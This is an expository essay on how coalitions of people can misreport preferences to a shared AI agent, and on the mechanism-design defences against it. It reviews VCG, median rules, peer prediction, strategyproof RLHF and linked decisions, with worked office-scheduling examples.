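# Collusion among people who report their preferences repeatedly to a shared AI agent

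## The setting: several people report their preferences to one AI agent, again and again

An AI agent that works for several people has to find out what each of them wants and combine the answers into a single decision. It often does this repeatedly for the same people, such as a household, a project team or the residents of a building. Anyone who understands how the agent combines the answers has some reason to misreport their own preferences. Collusion here means that some of the people coordinate what they tell the agent so that it decides in their favour more often than it would if they answered honestly.

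Nearly all the relevant theory comes from economists, who worked on this problem long before such systems existed, mostly in the context of auctions, regulation and firms. The theory applies to an AI agent only as far as the agent meets the theory's assumptions, for instance that it commits to a rule in advance.

Suppose three colleagues, Anna, Ben and Carla, share an AI assistant that decides every Monday whether the team meets that week in the office or by video. Each of them privately tells it which option they prefer and whether the preference is weak or strong. The assistant picks the option with more total weight, counting a strong preference for more than a weak one. Ben and Carla have agreed to compare notes every Sunday evening. If one of them cares a lot about the coming week, both report a strong preference for that person's option, whatever the other really thinks. Anna reports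 honestly and loses some weeks that she would have won if Ben and Carla had also reported honestly. The assistant receives only the three reports, and none of them looks unusual.

Anna, Ben and Carla are the principals, the people whose preferences the AI agent should serve. A principal's type is his or her true preference in one round, including how strong it is, and a report is what the principal tells the AI agent. The aggregation rule turns a round's reports into a decision. Ben and Carla form a coalition. Economists mostly use "principal" and "agent" the other way round. In *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026), for example, each principal picks a mechanism, and the agents on that principal's team report their types.

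The AI agent has two main defences. It can cross-check, comparing one principal's report with the others' and rewarding or penalising it accordingly. It can also link decisions, so that a claim made one week puts the principal at a disadvantage in another. In theory, both work fairly well against one person acting alone, but Ben and Carla acting together are harder to defend against.

Current AI systems struggle with an easier version of the task, in which the priorities are fixed in advance. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models, each serving several simulated users. The interfaces had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers put everyone's requests, labelled by name, into a single user message. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when the users agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted.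 The best model at scheduling meetings found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. The researchers left the general problem of weighing users' preferences against each other to future work.

### Assistance games, with one principal and with several

The assistance game is the usual formal model of an AI agent that learns what somebody wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it for one human and one robot. The human knows the reward function, while the robot knows only which reward functions are possible and how likely each is, and learns by watching the human act. Both receive the human's reward, so the human has an incentive to teach the robot.

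Teaching an AI agent can mean acting differently than one would alone. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a real preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. So the person does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 now for 3.2 later. People choose their actions based on how the AI agent will respond, and with a single principal this helps everyone.

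Repetition makes the problem hard even when the human and the AI have no conflict of interest. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied one human whose preference can change every round. Over many rounds, their algorithms come close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

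Conflict arises when there are several principals. Two workshop papers from 2020 share the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and most of their authors. Here, "the bandit paper" means Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), and "the collegial paper" means Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020). In both, each of N principals has a private reward function and acts first, so the AI agent can learn from their actions. The AI agent then acts to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, usually the sum. Because each principal maximises only his or her own reward, each has a reason to mislead the AI agent, using the same skill that made the paperclip-maker a good teacher.

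In the collegial paper, Fickinger and colleagues showed how easily people can manipulate a common learning method, which sets the AI agent's behaviour to match the average of what they demonstrate. A strategic person decides what the average should be, multiplies it by the number of people and subtracts what the others have shown. Suppose the AI agent sets a thermostat to the mean of three requests. If Anna asks for 20 degrees and Carla for 22, Ben gets the 22 he wants by asking for 24. If Carla also wants 22 and coordinates with Ben, each need only ask for 23, exaggerating by one degree instead of the two Ben needed alone.

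Misreporting is a concern for aggregation rules in general, not just averaging. By Gibbard's theorem, any procedure for collective choice with more than two possible outcomes and no dictator will, in some situations, leave somebody whose best report depends on what the others report. Every way around the theorem adds limits on what people may want, payments, or a disincentive to lie. The theorem also applies to how developers train AI models. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k people who compare a model's outputs to steer its training towards what they like. One strategic person among the k can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Some methods make honesty everyone's best strategy, but without further assumptions, in the worst case they leave the group with at most 1/k of the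 welfare it could have had. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats people who give such feedback as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule.

Office or video is a choice between two outcomes, so the theorem does not rule out a simple majority vote, where nobody gains by voting against their own preference. But a majority vote ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. If the AI agent gives strength any weight, and claiming a strong preference carries no penalty, everybody does best by reporting "strong" every week, and the agent can no longer tell from the reports whose preferences are strong. Linking is meant to solve this problem.

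### When misleading the AI agent costs something

The two papers explore another way out, in which the report is an action with consequences. The bandit paper builds a small repeated game called the "bandit apprentice". In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, with different payoffs. Here, each principal knows what every arm is worth to them. In each round, the AI agent either pulls an arm itself or lets one principal pull one. The agent sees which arm the principal pulled but never the payoff. It tries to maximise the average payoff across principals.

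People can choose honestly and still miss the arm that is best for the group. Suppose one principal values three arms at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. If each honestly pulls their favourite, neither pulls the middle arm, even though it has the highest combined value (0.8, against 0.6 for each of the others). The AI agent therefore needs to know how strongly people feel, but they can exaggerate this.

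A principal who pulls a second-best arm to mislead the AI agent immediately loses the difference in value between that arm and the best one. Fickinger and colleagues analyse the case in which each principal gets T turns and the AI agent then makes one decision. If Δ is the gap between a principal's best arm and the next best, and R* is the value of the best, then misleading in a share 1 − γ of the turns loses at least (1 − γ)TΔ, while the final decision is worth at most R*. Once T exceeds R*/((1 − γ)Δ), honest play beats any strategy that shows the favourite in less than a share γ of turns, whatever the others do. With arms worth 0.6 and 0.4, and γ at 90%, that takes more than 30 turns. The figure depends heavily on the AI agent deciding only once. If it made a hundred decisions, lying could win a hundred times as much, and the threshold would rise to 3,000 turns.

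The collegial paper puts the same idea more generally. Each principal receives β times the reward from their own demonstration, plus the reward from what the AI agent does next. A game is collegial if β is large enough, meaning that people earn enough of their reward through their own work. When rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, β > M is sufficient for any aggregation rule, because a misleading demonstration loses a principal at least β and gains them at most M. Smaller values of β still reduce manipulation. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a third of possible preferences give a voter some occasion to manipulate. This happens when the vote is heading for a three-way tie and the voter may prefer to secure their second choice. If voters get as much reward from the vote itself as from the outcome, so that β = 1, the share falls to a ninth.

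Anna, Ben and Carla get no such protection, because they lose nothing by telling an assistant "strong" and β is zero. The collegial condition suits an AI agent that learns by watching people do work they care about. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that a group of pranksters trained into racist talk within a day in 2016. They argue that Tay would have been safe if it had read people's work accounts instead of an anonymous Twitter feed. The pranksters' messages were both extreme and very numerous. The paper deals mainly with how extreme they were, but a coalition's advantage is that it can send many.

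Both papers cover only single deviators. They require that each principal have a best strategy regardless of what the others do, and neither calculates what a group could gain. The collegial bound is easy to extend to groups, at least when a demonstration is a single action. If Ben and Carla cannot compensate each other, β > M still deters them, since whichever of them misleads loses at least β and gains at most M. If they can, the pair loses at least β from Ben's one lie but each may gain up to M, so β has to exceed 2M. For a coalition of k, β has to exceed kM, so larger coalitions are harder to deter.

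### What repetition changes

Repeated reports give the AI agent a record. A single report of a strong preference is uninformative, but a year of them may show that Ben claims strong preferences more often than he could plausibly have them. A quota on strong reports builds on this idea. The AI agent can also let this week's report affect later decisions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) presents a framework in which the reporting parties are themselves AI agents and the mechanism can correlate rewards and future opportunities across participants.

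A coalition gains at least as much from repetition. Its members have time to learn what each of them wants and how the AI agent responds, and they can punish a member who defects. They can also take turns getting what they want, which lets them compensate each other without money. Suppose the assistant ignores how strongly people feel and simply counts votes. In any one week, Ben and Carla cannot both gain by misreporting, because if both wanted the losing option, their two honest votes would already have carried it. But they can both gain over two weeks. Say Ben badly wants the office in the first week, while Carla and Anna mildly prefer video. In the second week, Carla badly wants the office, while Ben and Anna mildly prefer video. Honest votes give video both times. If Ben and Carla vote for the office both times, each wins the week they care about most and gives up the other, and Anna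 loses twice. Counting votes is therefore safe from collusion in a single week but not over two. In the bandit game, too, a principal's strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the model allows turn-taking, although the analysis does not look for it.

### Forms of collusion, and a way to measure it

Ben and Carla are a partial coalition, since Anna is outside it. A grand coalition would contain all three. Economists worry a lot about grand coalitions because when all the bidders in an auction collude, the seller gets less money. Grand coalitions are less of a problem for an AI agent whose only aim is the welfare of these three people, because if they coordinate and all end up better off, the agent has achieved its aim. They are a concern again if they harm someone else, such as an employer who pays for the office. For a shared assistant, the partial coalition is probably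 the more important case.

Coalitions also differ in whether members can make side payments, in money, favours or support in a later week. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, define a profitable manipulation by one voter as a ballot that produces a winner the voter truly ranks above the one an honest ballot would produce. Without side payments, the natural extension to a coalition is that every member must be better off. With side payments, only the members' total benefit has to rise, so more lies become worth telling. Collusion may be explicit, as in the Sunday messages, or tacit, if Ben and Carla each notice that backing the other tends to benefit them later. One person may also run several accounts, which looks the same in the record as a coalition, but then there are no gains to divide and nobody who could defect.

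People who honestly want the same thing should not count as colluding. Ben and Carla may both live an hour from the office and both report a strong preference for video every week. Their reports match because their types do, but the AI agent cannot see their types. A workable criterion is whether each would have filed the same report without any understanding with the other, but that is a counterfactual the agent cannot observe directly. If it treats agreement itself as suspicious, it will penalise people who honestly share a preference.

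For a quantitative definition, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of markets in which software agents hire and pay one another, offer a usable one. It has two numbers, a coalition size τ and a gain B. A mechanism is (τ, B)-collusion-resistant if, for every coalition C of at most τ participants and every coordinated strategy in a stated class,

E[total utility of C when its members coordinate] − E[total utility of C when everyone behaves as intended] ≤ B.

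The definition assumes in both terms that everyone outside C behaves as intended, so it does not cover two rival coalitions acting at once. It adds up the members' utilities, which fits coalitions that can make side payments. If Ben gains 5 and Carla loses 4, the pair has gained 1, although Carla would refuse the deal without compensation. Sun and colleagues treat one person with several accounts as a separate case. In certain auctions, a bidder gains nothing by using false names, and they count that result as τ = 1 and B = 0. It does not bear on collusion among different people.

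Other guarantees limit the outcome a coalition can reach rather than how much it gains. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which is about training models to reflect a mixed population, shows that if a group makes up a share w of the population and has one common favourite, it cannot push the probability of that favourite above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting together. A fifth of the population could therefore reach 60% at most, which is a meaningful but loose limit.

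When the same people report every week, B also needs a stated time period. A bound that holds per round allows Ben and Carla to make a gain too small to notice on any one Monday, which adds up to 200 times as much after 200 Mondays.

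## A single decision: how a coalition defeats truthful mechanisms and cross-checks

When the AI agent makes only one decision, nobody's report can count against them later. The agent has to discourage exaggeration within that round, and the standard method is to charge people for the effect their reports have on everyone else.

### The VCG rule, and how two people beat it

Three economists developed the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule between 1961 and 1973. Every principal reports how much each option is worth to them in money, and the AI agent picks the option with the highest total. For each principal, the agent then works out which option would have won without that person's report. The principal pays however much better off the others would have been with that option, according to their own reports. Only principals whose reports change the decision pay anything, and economists call them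 pivotal.

Write x for the winning option, v(x) for its true value to one principal, and R(x) for the sum of the values that everyone else reports for it. The principal's benefit after payment is

v(x) + R(x) − max R(y),

where the last term is the highest total the others could have had from any option y. That term does not depend on the principal's own report. The report can only influence which option wins, so the principal wants the option with the largest v(x) + R(x). An honest report makes the AI agent choose exactly that option. This holds whatever the others report, even if they are lying.

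This guarantee does not hold when two people misreport together. For example, suppose three principals, A, B and C, are choosing between options a and b. A and B each value a at 1, C values b at 10, and nobody values the other option. If everyone is honest, b wins by 10 to 2, and C pays 2. If A alone reports 11, a wins by 12 to 10, but A is then pivotal and pays 9 for something worth 1. If A and B both report 11, a wins by 22 to 10. Without A's report, a would still have won by 11 to 10, so A is not pivotal, and the same goes for B. Neither pays anything, so each is better off by 1 than under honest reporting, while total value falls from 10 to 2.

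When a wins, A pays 10 minus whatever B reported, or nothing if B reported 10 or more. B's payment depends on A's report in the same way, so each person's lie lowers the other's payment. If they lie only moderately and both report 6, a wins but each pays 4, which is more than the outcome is worth to them. They profit only if each reports more than 9. Capping the reports would not help, because C has to be able to report 10, and A and B pay nothing if they both report 10.

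A and B also need no side payments, since each gains directly. A could even report honestly again and lose nothing, because B's report of 11 is enough to determine the decision. B would then pay 9.

In an auction for one item, the VCG rule becomes the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer, 2018) describes two bidders with values of 10 and 9. The first would normally pay 9, but can bribe the second to bid 1 and then pay only 1 for the item. The item still goes to the person who values it most, and only the seller loses. The collusion between A and B is more damaging because it produces the wrong decision and an outsider bears the loss.

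### Green and Laffont's impossibility result

Changing the payments cannot solve the problem in general. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published the main result in 1979. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) summarises this early work as showing that no mechanism can both make honesty everyone's best strategy and always reach the efficient outcome if people can collude with side payments. A mechanism is "collusion-proof" here if no coalition can raise its members' total benefit.

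The VCG formula shows why. For broad classes of preferences, every efficient rule that makes honesty each person's best strategy has the same form, except that any fee that doesn't depend on the payer's own report may replace the last term. Suppose B adds one unit to the reported value of option x. If x wins, A benefits by one unit, so A would pay B to do it unless A's fee also rises by one. But since the fee can't depend on A's report, it would also have to rise when A's report makes another option win. B's extra unit does nothing for A in that case, so A would pay B to report one unit less. No fee can therefore remove A's incentive to pay B in both cases.

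A coalition can also do damage by understating what its members want. Suppose a building has two identical parking spaces and four residents who value a space at 10, 5, 4 and 1. Under VCG, the first two get the spaces and pay 4 each, the highest losing value. If the second resident reports 0 instead, the first and third get the spaces and pay 1 each. The first resident now gains 9 instead of 6 and can give 2 to the second, who would have gained only 1 by reporting honestly. Both are better off, but a space has gone to the third resident, who values it less than the second does.

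Limiting coalitions to two people does not help much. A mechanism is bribeproof if nobody can pay one other person to misreport in a way that benefits both. Mihalák and colleagues recount that, for many kinds of problem, the only bribeproof mechanisms ignore the reports and fix the outcome in advance. They found an exception for dividing up work when each person's cost per unit is either low or high. Everyone receives the same payment per unit, halfway between the two costs. This is bribeproof as long as nobody's report can change another person's workload by more than it changes their own. One of their main cases is buying a route through a network whose links belong to different people. There, no such mechanism works if a third cost level is possible or three people can collude. Anna, Ben and Carla can each prefer office or video, weakly or strongly, so each has four possible types rather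 than two.

Hagen shows that side payments limit which mechanisms can prevent collusion. In his model, a buyer needs many units of a good from several suppliers with private costs. If suppliers can pay each other or swap units, the only collusion-proof mechanisms offer a fixed price per unit and let each supplier choose a quantity. No supplier's report affects another's price, so suppliers have no reason to bribe each other to misreport.

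If suppliers cannot compensate each other, the buyer has more freedom. She can prepare as many prices as there are suppliers, start with the highest and move to a lower one whenever suppliers drop out. A group can raise the final price only if someone who should have dropped out stays in, and that person then sells at a loss. This procedure therefore meets a weaker standard, that no coordinated lie makes one member better off without making another worse off. But no mechanism that meets even this weaker standard can always assign a required quantity to the cheapest suppliers.

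### Asking people who their partners are

The impossibility result assumes that people report only their own valuations. If the AI agent knew that A and B were acting together, it could treat them as one principal who values option a at 2. That principal would have to pay 10 to win under VCG, so it would rather report honestly. But A and B have no reason to reveal their partnership under plain VCG, since they pay nothing if they hide it.

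Chen and Micali (2012), in *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, designed a mechanism for allocating a limited number of copies of a good. It allows any number of coalitions, whose members can exchange money and coordinate perfectly. Each person reports a valuation and the coalition they belong to. Every coalition does best by telling its members to report both truthfully, whatever everyone else does. The resulting allocation is always efficient.

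It assumes that the designer knows the most that anyone could value a copy and can impose high fines. In *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, Deckelbaum and Micali (2017) removed both assumptions by letting people submit any kind of message, not only valuations and coalitions. Their mechanism also works when the designer doesn't know who colludes with whom. However, they proved that no such mechanism exists for unrestricted combinatorial auctions, where people can attach any value to any bundle of different goods, even with extra assumptions. Chen, Micali and Valiant likewise say that earlier protections vanish in combinatorial auctions when colluders coordinate freely and the designer knows nothing about the players.

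The positive result might apply to an AI agent that allocates identical parking spaces, but an agent that allocates rooms, time slots and equipment together is closer to the impossible case. The method also relies on what Hagen describes as fixed coalitions, where each person belongs to one coalition and the designer does not know which. Colleagues who cooperate on one issue and compete on another may have no clear honest answer about which coalition they belong to.

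All of this requires payments, and an office assistant usually cannot charge anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues also say payment rules are often impractical for people who give feedback on AI models, and use a median instead.

### Why the median resists coalitions

A median rule can resist coalitions without using payments if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper on them is the standard reference for the result that nobody can gain by misreporting to a median rule.

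Suppose five residents want the heating at 18, 19, 21, 23 and 24 degrees, and the AI agent sets it to the median, 21. The two who want it warmer can't change the median by reporting 30, because their numbers are already above it. The median would rise only if someone who wants 21 or less reported a number above 21. But the resident who wants 21 already has it, and those who want 18 and 19 would move further from their ideal. The same is true of lowering the median, so any coalition that shifts it includes someone who ends up worse off. If the agent used the mean instead, the two could raise the temperature by themselves.

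A majority vote between office and video is a median rule with only two options, which is why Ben and Carla could not both gain from misreporting in a single week.

Side payments remove this protection. The residents at 23 and 24 can pay the one at 21 to report 24, which moves the median to 23. If each degree matters equally to everyone, the two payers gain 2 each and the resident they bribed loses 2, so the coalition gains 2 overall. The residents at 18 and 19 lose 2 each. As in the two-week majority vote, the bribe can be support in a later round instead of money.

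The rule also requires that the options lie along a single line and that each person's preferences be single-peaked, meaning that they like an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Someone who likes the office either cold enough to save money or properly warm, but dislikes anything in between, does not meet this condition. When a single decision covers several issues, a coalition can trade one issue for another within it.

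### The median in training from human feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes medians over many issues at once. It is meant for training a model on comparisons from k people, each of whom judges n pairs of outputs. It describes outputs by d features, which might include length or formality, and represents each person's preferences as one weight per feature.

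The algorithm first estimates each person's weights from their comparisons by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" in the name). Because these estimates are uncertain, it computes a range of plausible values around each one. For every combination of plausible values, it then takes the median of each feature's weight across people. It scores each behaviour using the medians least favourable to that behaviour, and chooses the one with the highest score.

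If the algorithm had everyone's exact reported weights, honesty would be each person's best strategy. Estimation errors can make lying beneficial, because they can change which side of zero a median falls on. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with high probability, one person can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is larger when that person's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons, n, halves the bound.

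The proven loss to the group is of order √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n), where k is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons per person, and κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of people, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons per person to keep it constant. With enough people and data, the algorithm approaches the best possible result, which exactly strategyproof methods cannot do without further assumptions. This result assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others.

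The first part of the cost also depends on the median being close to the average in a large group, which requires preferences to be distributed roughly symmetrically. If 60% of people put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +10 on it, the average is 3.4, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The model would then act against the minority's strong preference, even though the group as a whole would benefit from following it.

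The theorem on lying covers only one person lying while everyone else's data stays fixed. It gives no guarantee against coalitions, and the following example shows that no such guarantee can hold in general, even with perfect data. Anna, Ben and Carla are training a model whose answers can be short or long and informal or formal. A positive weight on length means a person prefers long answers, and a positive weight on formality means they prefer formal ones.

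| | Weight on length | Weight on formality | Benefit if all are honest | Benefit if Ben and Carla both report 3 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |
| Ben | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Carla | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Total | | | 2 | −2 |

Honest reports give a median of −1 on both features, so the model writes short, informal answers. If Ben and Carla both report 3 on both features, both medians become 3 and the answers become long and formal. Each gives up the feature they care about less to get the one they care about more, and neither has to compensate the other person. Neither could do this alone, because Anna and the remaining honest person would outvote any change the liar wanted.

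### Testing one person's report against another's

Cross-checks rely on the fact that one person's preferences or knowledge are often evidence about another's. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1985 and 1988 how a designer can use this evidence to set payments that make honesty worthwhile.

Suppose Ben and Carla work on the same project and tend to care about the same weeks. When Ben has a strong preference, Carla has one 70% of the time, and when his is weak, she has one only 30% of the time. The AI agent attaches a bet to any report of "strong" by Ben. He wins 3 points if Carla also reports "strong" and loses 7 if she reports "weak". If his preference is strong, he expects 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0, so he breaks even on average. If he is lying, he expects 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 7 = −4. Raising both stakes in proportion makes the expected loss from lying as large as the designer likes, while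 an honest Ben still breaks even.

The scheme works only if the AI agent knows the probabilities and Ben can bear the losses. If the agent is wrong about him, for example because he is new and his preferences are unusual, he loses points by being honest.

It also assumes that Carla is honest. If the agent gives her the same bet and both people agree always to report "strong", each wins 3 points every time. Raising the stakes tenfold would deter a lone liar ten times as much, but it would also give each of the pair 30 points, provided they can agree on such a side contract.

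Peer prediction applies the same idea to ratings of a product or service, where nobody can check the truth directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it as a possible way to get truthful feedback for training AI models, along with VCG-style payments and strategyproof methods. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) explains it with the example of a customer rating a plumber.

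Good plumbers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 15%, and a customer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that her plumber is good. After a good experience, she thinks there is an 87% chance that another customer will be satisfied. After a bad one, she thinks there is a 39% chance. The system compares her rating with one other customer's and pays her only if they match. She gets $1.54 if both ratings are positive and $2.62 if both are negative. If the other customer is honest, she earns $1 more on average by being honest than by lying, whichever experience she had.

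An honest rater earns about $1.41 on average under these payments. If all raters always report "negative", each earns $2.62. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that in every scheme that uses a single comparison between yes-or-no ratings, some way of lying together pays better than honesty.

### What payments can do against colluding raters

Their remedy is to compare each rating with at least three others and to pay little for perfect agreement. Honest ratings are not always unanimous, because even a good plumber disappoints some customers, but raters who have agreed to give the same rating always match. In their version for four raters, a rating earns a substantial payment only if exactly two of the other three raters agree with it.

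How well such payments work depends on who colludes, when they coordinate and whether they can compensate each other. In the table, an equilibrium is a set of strategies where no rater gains by deviating alone. When only some raters collude, this condition applies only to the colluders.

| Who colludes | How they coordinate | Side payments | What Jurca and Faltings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All adopt one strategy before the experience | No | With four or more raters, honesty can be the only equilibrium in which all use the same strategy |
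| Everyone | Each has an individual strategy, set before the experience | No | Equilibria with lying always exist, but payments can ensure that none is better for everyone than honesty |
| Everyone | They share what they saw before reporting | No | No payments make honesty strictly better than lying |
| Everyone | Any | Yes | Prevention is impossible |
| Some | All adopt one strategy before the experience | No | Simulations always found payments that work, but there is no proof |
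| Some | Each has an individual strategy | No | Honesty cannot be best regardless of what the other colluders do if more than half collude |
| Some | They coordinate after the experience | Yes | One honest rater outside the coalition is enough, at a potentially very high cost |

The result for raters who share their experiences has a short proof. Suppose a rater already knows that n of the others will report "positive". For honest reporting to be her best choice, the payment for "positive" must be higher than the payment for "negative" if her experience was good, and lower if it was bad. But the payments depend only on her report and on n, which is the same in both cases, so they cannot satisfy both conditions. A cross-check works by making a rater's payment depend on reports she does not know, so it fails once she knows them all.

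An honest outsider brings back some of that uncertainty because the coalition does not know what the outsider will report, so payments can still work even when the coalition includes everyone else. Jurca and Faltings were thinking of one person who controls several accounts, but their calculation also applies to different people who share their gains.

Cost limits which coalitions can be deterred in practice. Jurca and Faltings generated 5,000 random problems with between 5 and 25 raters and calculated the cheapest payments that would deter a coalition. Where colluders could not compensate each other and honesty had to be best regardless of what other colluders did, protection cost almost nothing until about a third of the raters colluded. Beyond that, the cost grew exponentially, and beyond half no payments worked. Where colluders could make side payments, larger coalitions could still be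 deterred, but deterrence cost more at every coalition size, and the cost grew exponentially once more than half of the raters colluded. In both cases, the designer has to know how many people are colluding. Payments built for a large coalition do not necessarily deter a smaller one, though Jurca and Faltings expect this to matter little in practice.

One of their claims appears to be wrong. They argue that the four-rater scheme leaves honesty as the only equilibrium even if three raters collude without side payments, as long as the fourth is honest. But the scheme rewards three matching ratings out of four, so if three raters always report "negative", each receives the large payment whenever the fourth reports "positive", which happens 75% of the time in the plumber example. Raters in an entirely honest group receive a large payment less than a quarter of the time. None of the three would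 gain by switching to "positive" alone, because that would pay nothing.

### When preferences are independent

A cross-check would work poorly in Anna's office, even compared with the settings in these results. Ben and Carla are two of the three people reporting, and they compare notes on Sunday evening, when both already know what they want, so Anna's is the only report they cannot predict. In theory, one honest outsider can be enough to make a cross-check work, but only if Ben's and Carla's preferences are evidence about Anna's.

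Ratings usually meet this condition because all the customers dealt with the same plumber. Preferences may not meet it, because whether Ben wants to come to the office could depend on his childcare that week, while whether Anna does could depend on a dentist's appointment.

The earlier bet needs larger stakes to deter lying as the connection between Ben's and Carla's preferences weakens. Suppose the chance that Carla has a strong preference is 50% plus e when Ben's is strong, and 50% minus e when his is weak. Keep the bet fair for an honest Ben, and let S be the sum of what he can win and what he can lose. If he lies, he expects to lose 2eS. With e at 20 percentage points and S at 10, this is the loss of 4 points calculated above. With e at 1 percentage point, S has to be 200 to produce the same expected loss, so Ben would risk losing 102 points on a single report. With e at zero, he expects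 to lose nothing by lying, however large S is.

At that point, Ben expects the same payment for a given report whatever his true preference is. The AI agent can still charge Ben for reporting "strong", but Carla's report doesn't help it do so. An unusual report is then no evidence of lying, and two matching reports on one Monday are no evidence of collusion. Over many weeks, though, the reports of people with unrelated preferences should match only about as often as they would by chance.

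## Linking many decisions with quotas and a test of joint reports

Because Anna, Ben and Carla face a decision every Monday, the AI agent can also link their decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein analysed what linking can achieve in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007). Their mechanism uses no payments and includes a defence against coalitions. They applied it to voting, bargaining and public projects, under fairly strict assumptions.

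### A quota for each type

The mechanism treats K copies of the same decision as one problem. The AI agent first picks the rule it would apply in a single round if everyone were honest. This rule must be efficient, meaning no other rule would give one person more on average without giving someone else less. The agent then sets a quota for each type. A person who has a type with probability p must report it in pK rounds, up to rounding. Everyone files K reports within these quotas, and the agent applies the rule to each round's reports as if they were true.

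For the Monday meetings, let 2 stand for a strong preference for the office, 1 for a weak one, and −2 and −1 for a strong and a weak preference for video. Each of the three colleagues has each of these four preferences a quarter of the time, independently of the others and of earlier weeks. The AI agent adds up the three reports. It chooses the office if the sum is positive and video if it is negative, and tosses a coin if the sum is zero. Over 52 weeks, each person has to report each number exactly 13 times. A person gets 2 points when the agent chooses the option they strongly prefer, 1 point when it chooses the option they weakly prefer, and nothing otherwise.

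Ben can no longer report "strong" every week, and he has no reason to use his strong reports in weeks when he cares only weakly. If the others are honest, a strong report wins 78% of the time and a weak one 69%. Suppose Ben cares strongly in one week and weakly in another. Honest reports give him an average total of 2 × 0.78 + 0.69 = 2.25 points over the two weeks, and swapping them gives him 2 × 0.69 + 0.78 = 2.16. Ben can't gain by swapping under any efficient rule. If he could, the AI agent could have built the swap into the rule and made him better off without making anyone else worse off, so the rule would not have been efficient.

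Sometimes the quotas force people to lie. If Ben has 15 weeks with a strong preference for the office, he has to report something else in at least two of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein note that the share of rounds in which this happens shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it.

Even a few rounds can help. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in an extended version of *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, describe two voters with the same four types. When the voters disagree and only one cares strongly, a plain vote ends in a coin toss, so the stronger preference loses half the time. If the voters face two such decisions and each must mark exactly one as strong, the stronger preference loses only a quarter of the time.

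### What the theorem guarantees

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that for any efficient rule there is a sequence of such mechanisms, one for each K, with five properties:

1. There is an equilibrium in which everyone reports as truthfully as the quotas allow.
2. In these equilibria, the chance that any given round's decision differs from the one the rule would make with everyone's true types goes to zero as K grows.
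3. A person who reports as truthfully as the quotas allow secures an average payoff that approaches what he or she would get if everyone were honest, whatever the others do.
4. In every equilibrium, including dishonest ones, everyone's average payoff approaches that same level.
5. Starting from any equilibrium, the most that any member of a coalition can gain from a joint deviation goes to zero.

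The third property, the guaranteed payoff, supports the last two. If everyone can secure the honest payoff by reporting truthfully, nobody accepts less in equilibrium. And because the rule is efficient, nobody can get more unless somebody else gets less. To secure this payoff, Anna doesn't need to know what Ben and Carla want, how often they want it or whether they are colluding. Some later mechanisms start from such guarantees.

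The first property needed a correction. Jackson and Sonnenschein had defined "as truthfully as the quotas allow" as telling the fewest possible lies. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) gave a counterexample with one person, three rounds and three types, a, b and c. The person has to report each type once. Suppose their true types are a, a and b. Reporting a, c and b takes one lie. But if they hate the decision meant for type c when their type is a, they would rather report a, b and c, which takes two lies.

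The original proof showed only that people never need to shuffle their true types among rounds. Ball and colleagues proved that people who avoid such shuffling lie at most n − 1 times as often as their quotas require, where n is the number of types. With four types, Ben may therefore lie up to three times as often as his quotas require. The share of lies still goes to zero as K grows, so the theorem holds once the definition is loosened.

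### How many rounds it takes

All five properties describe what happens as K grows, but an office assistant may make only 52 decisions a year. Hortala-Vallve (2007) showed in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions* that linking a finite number of decisions never achieves full efficiency.

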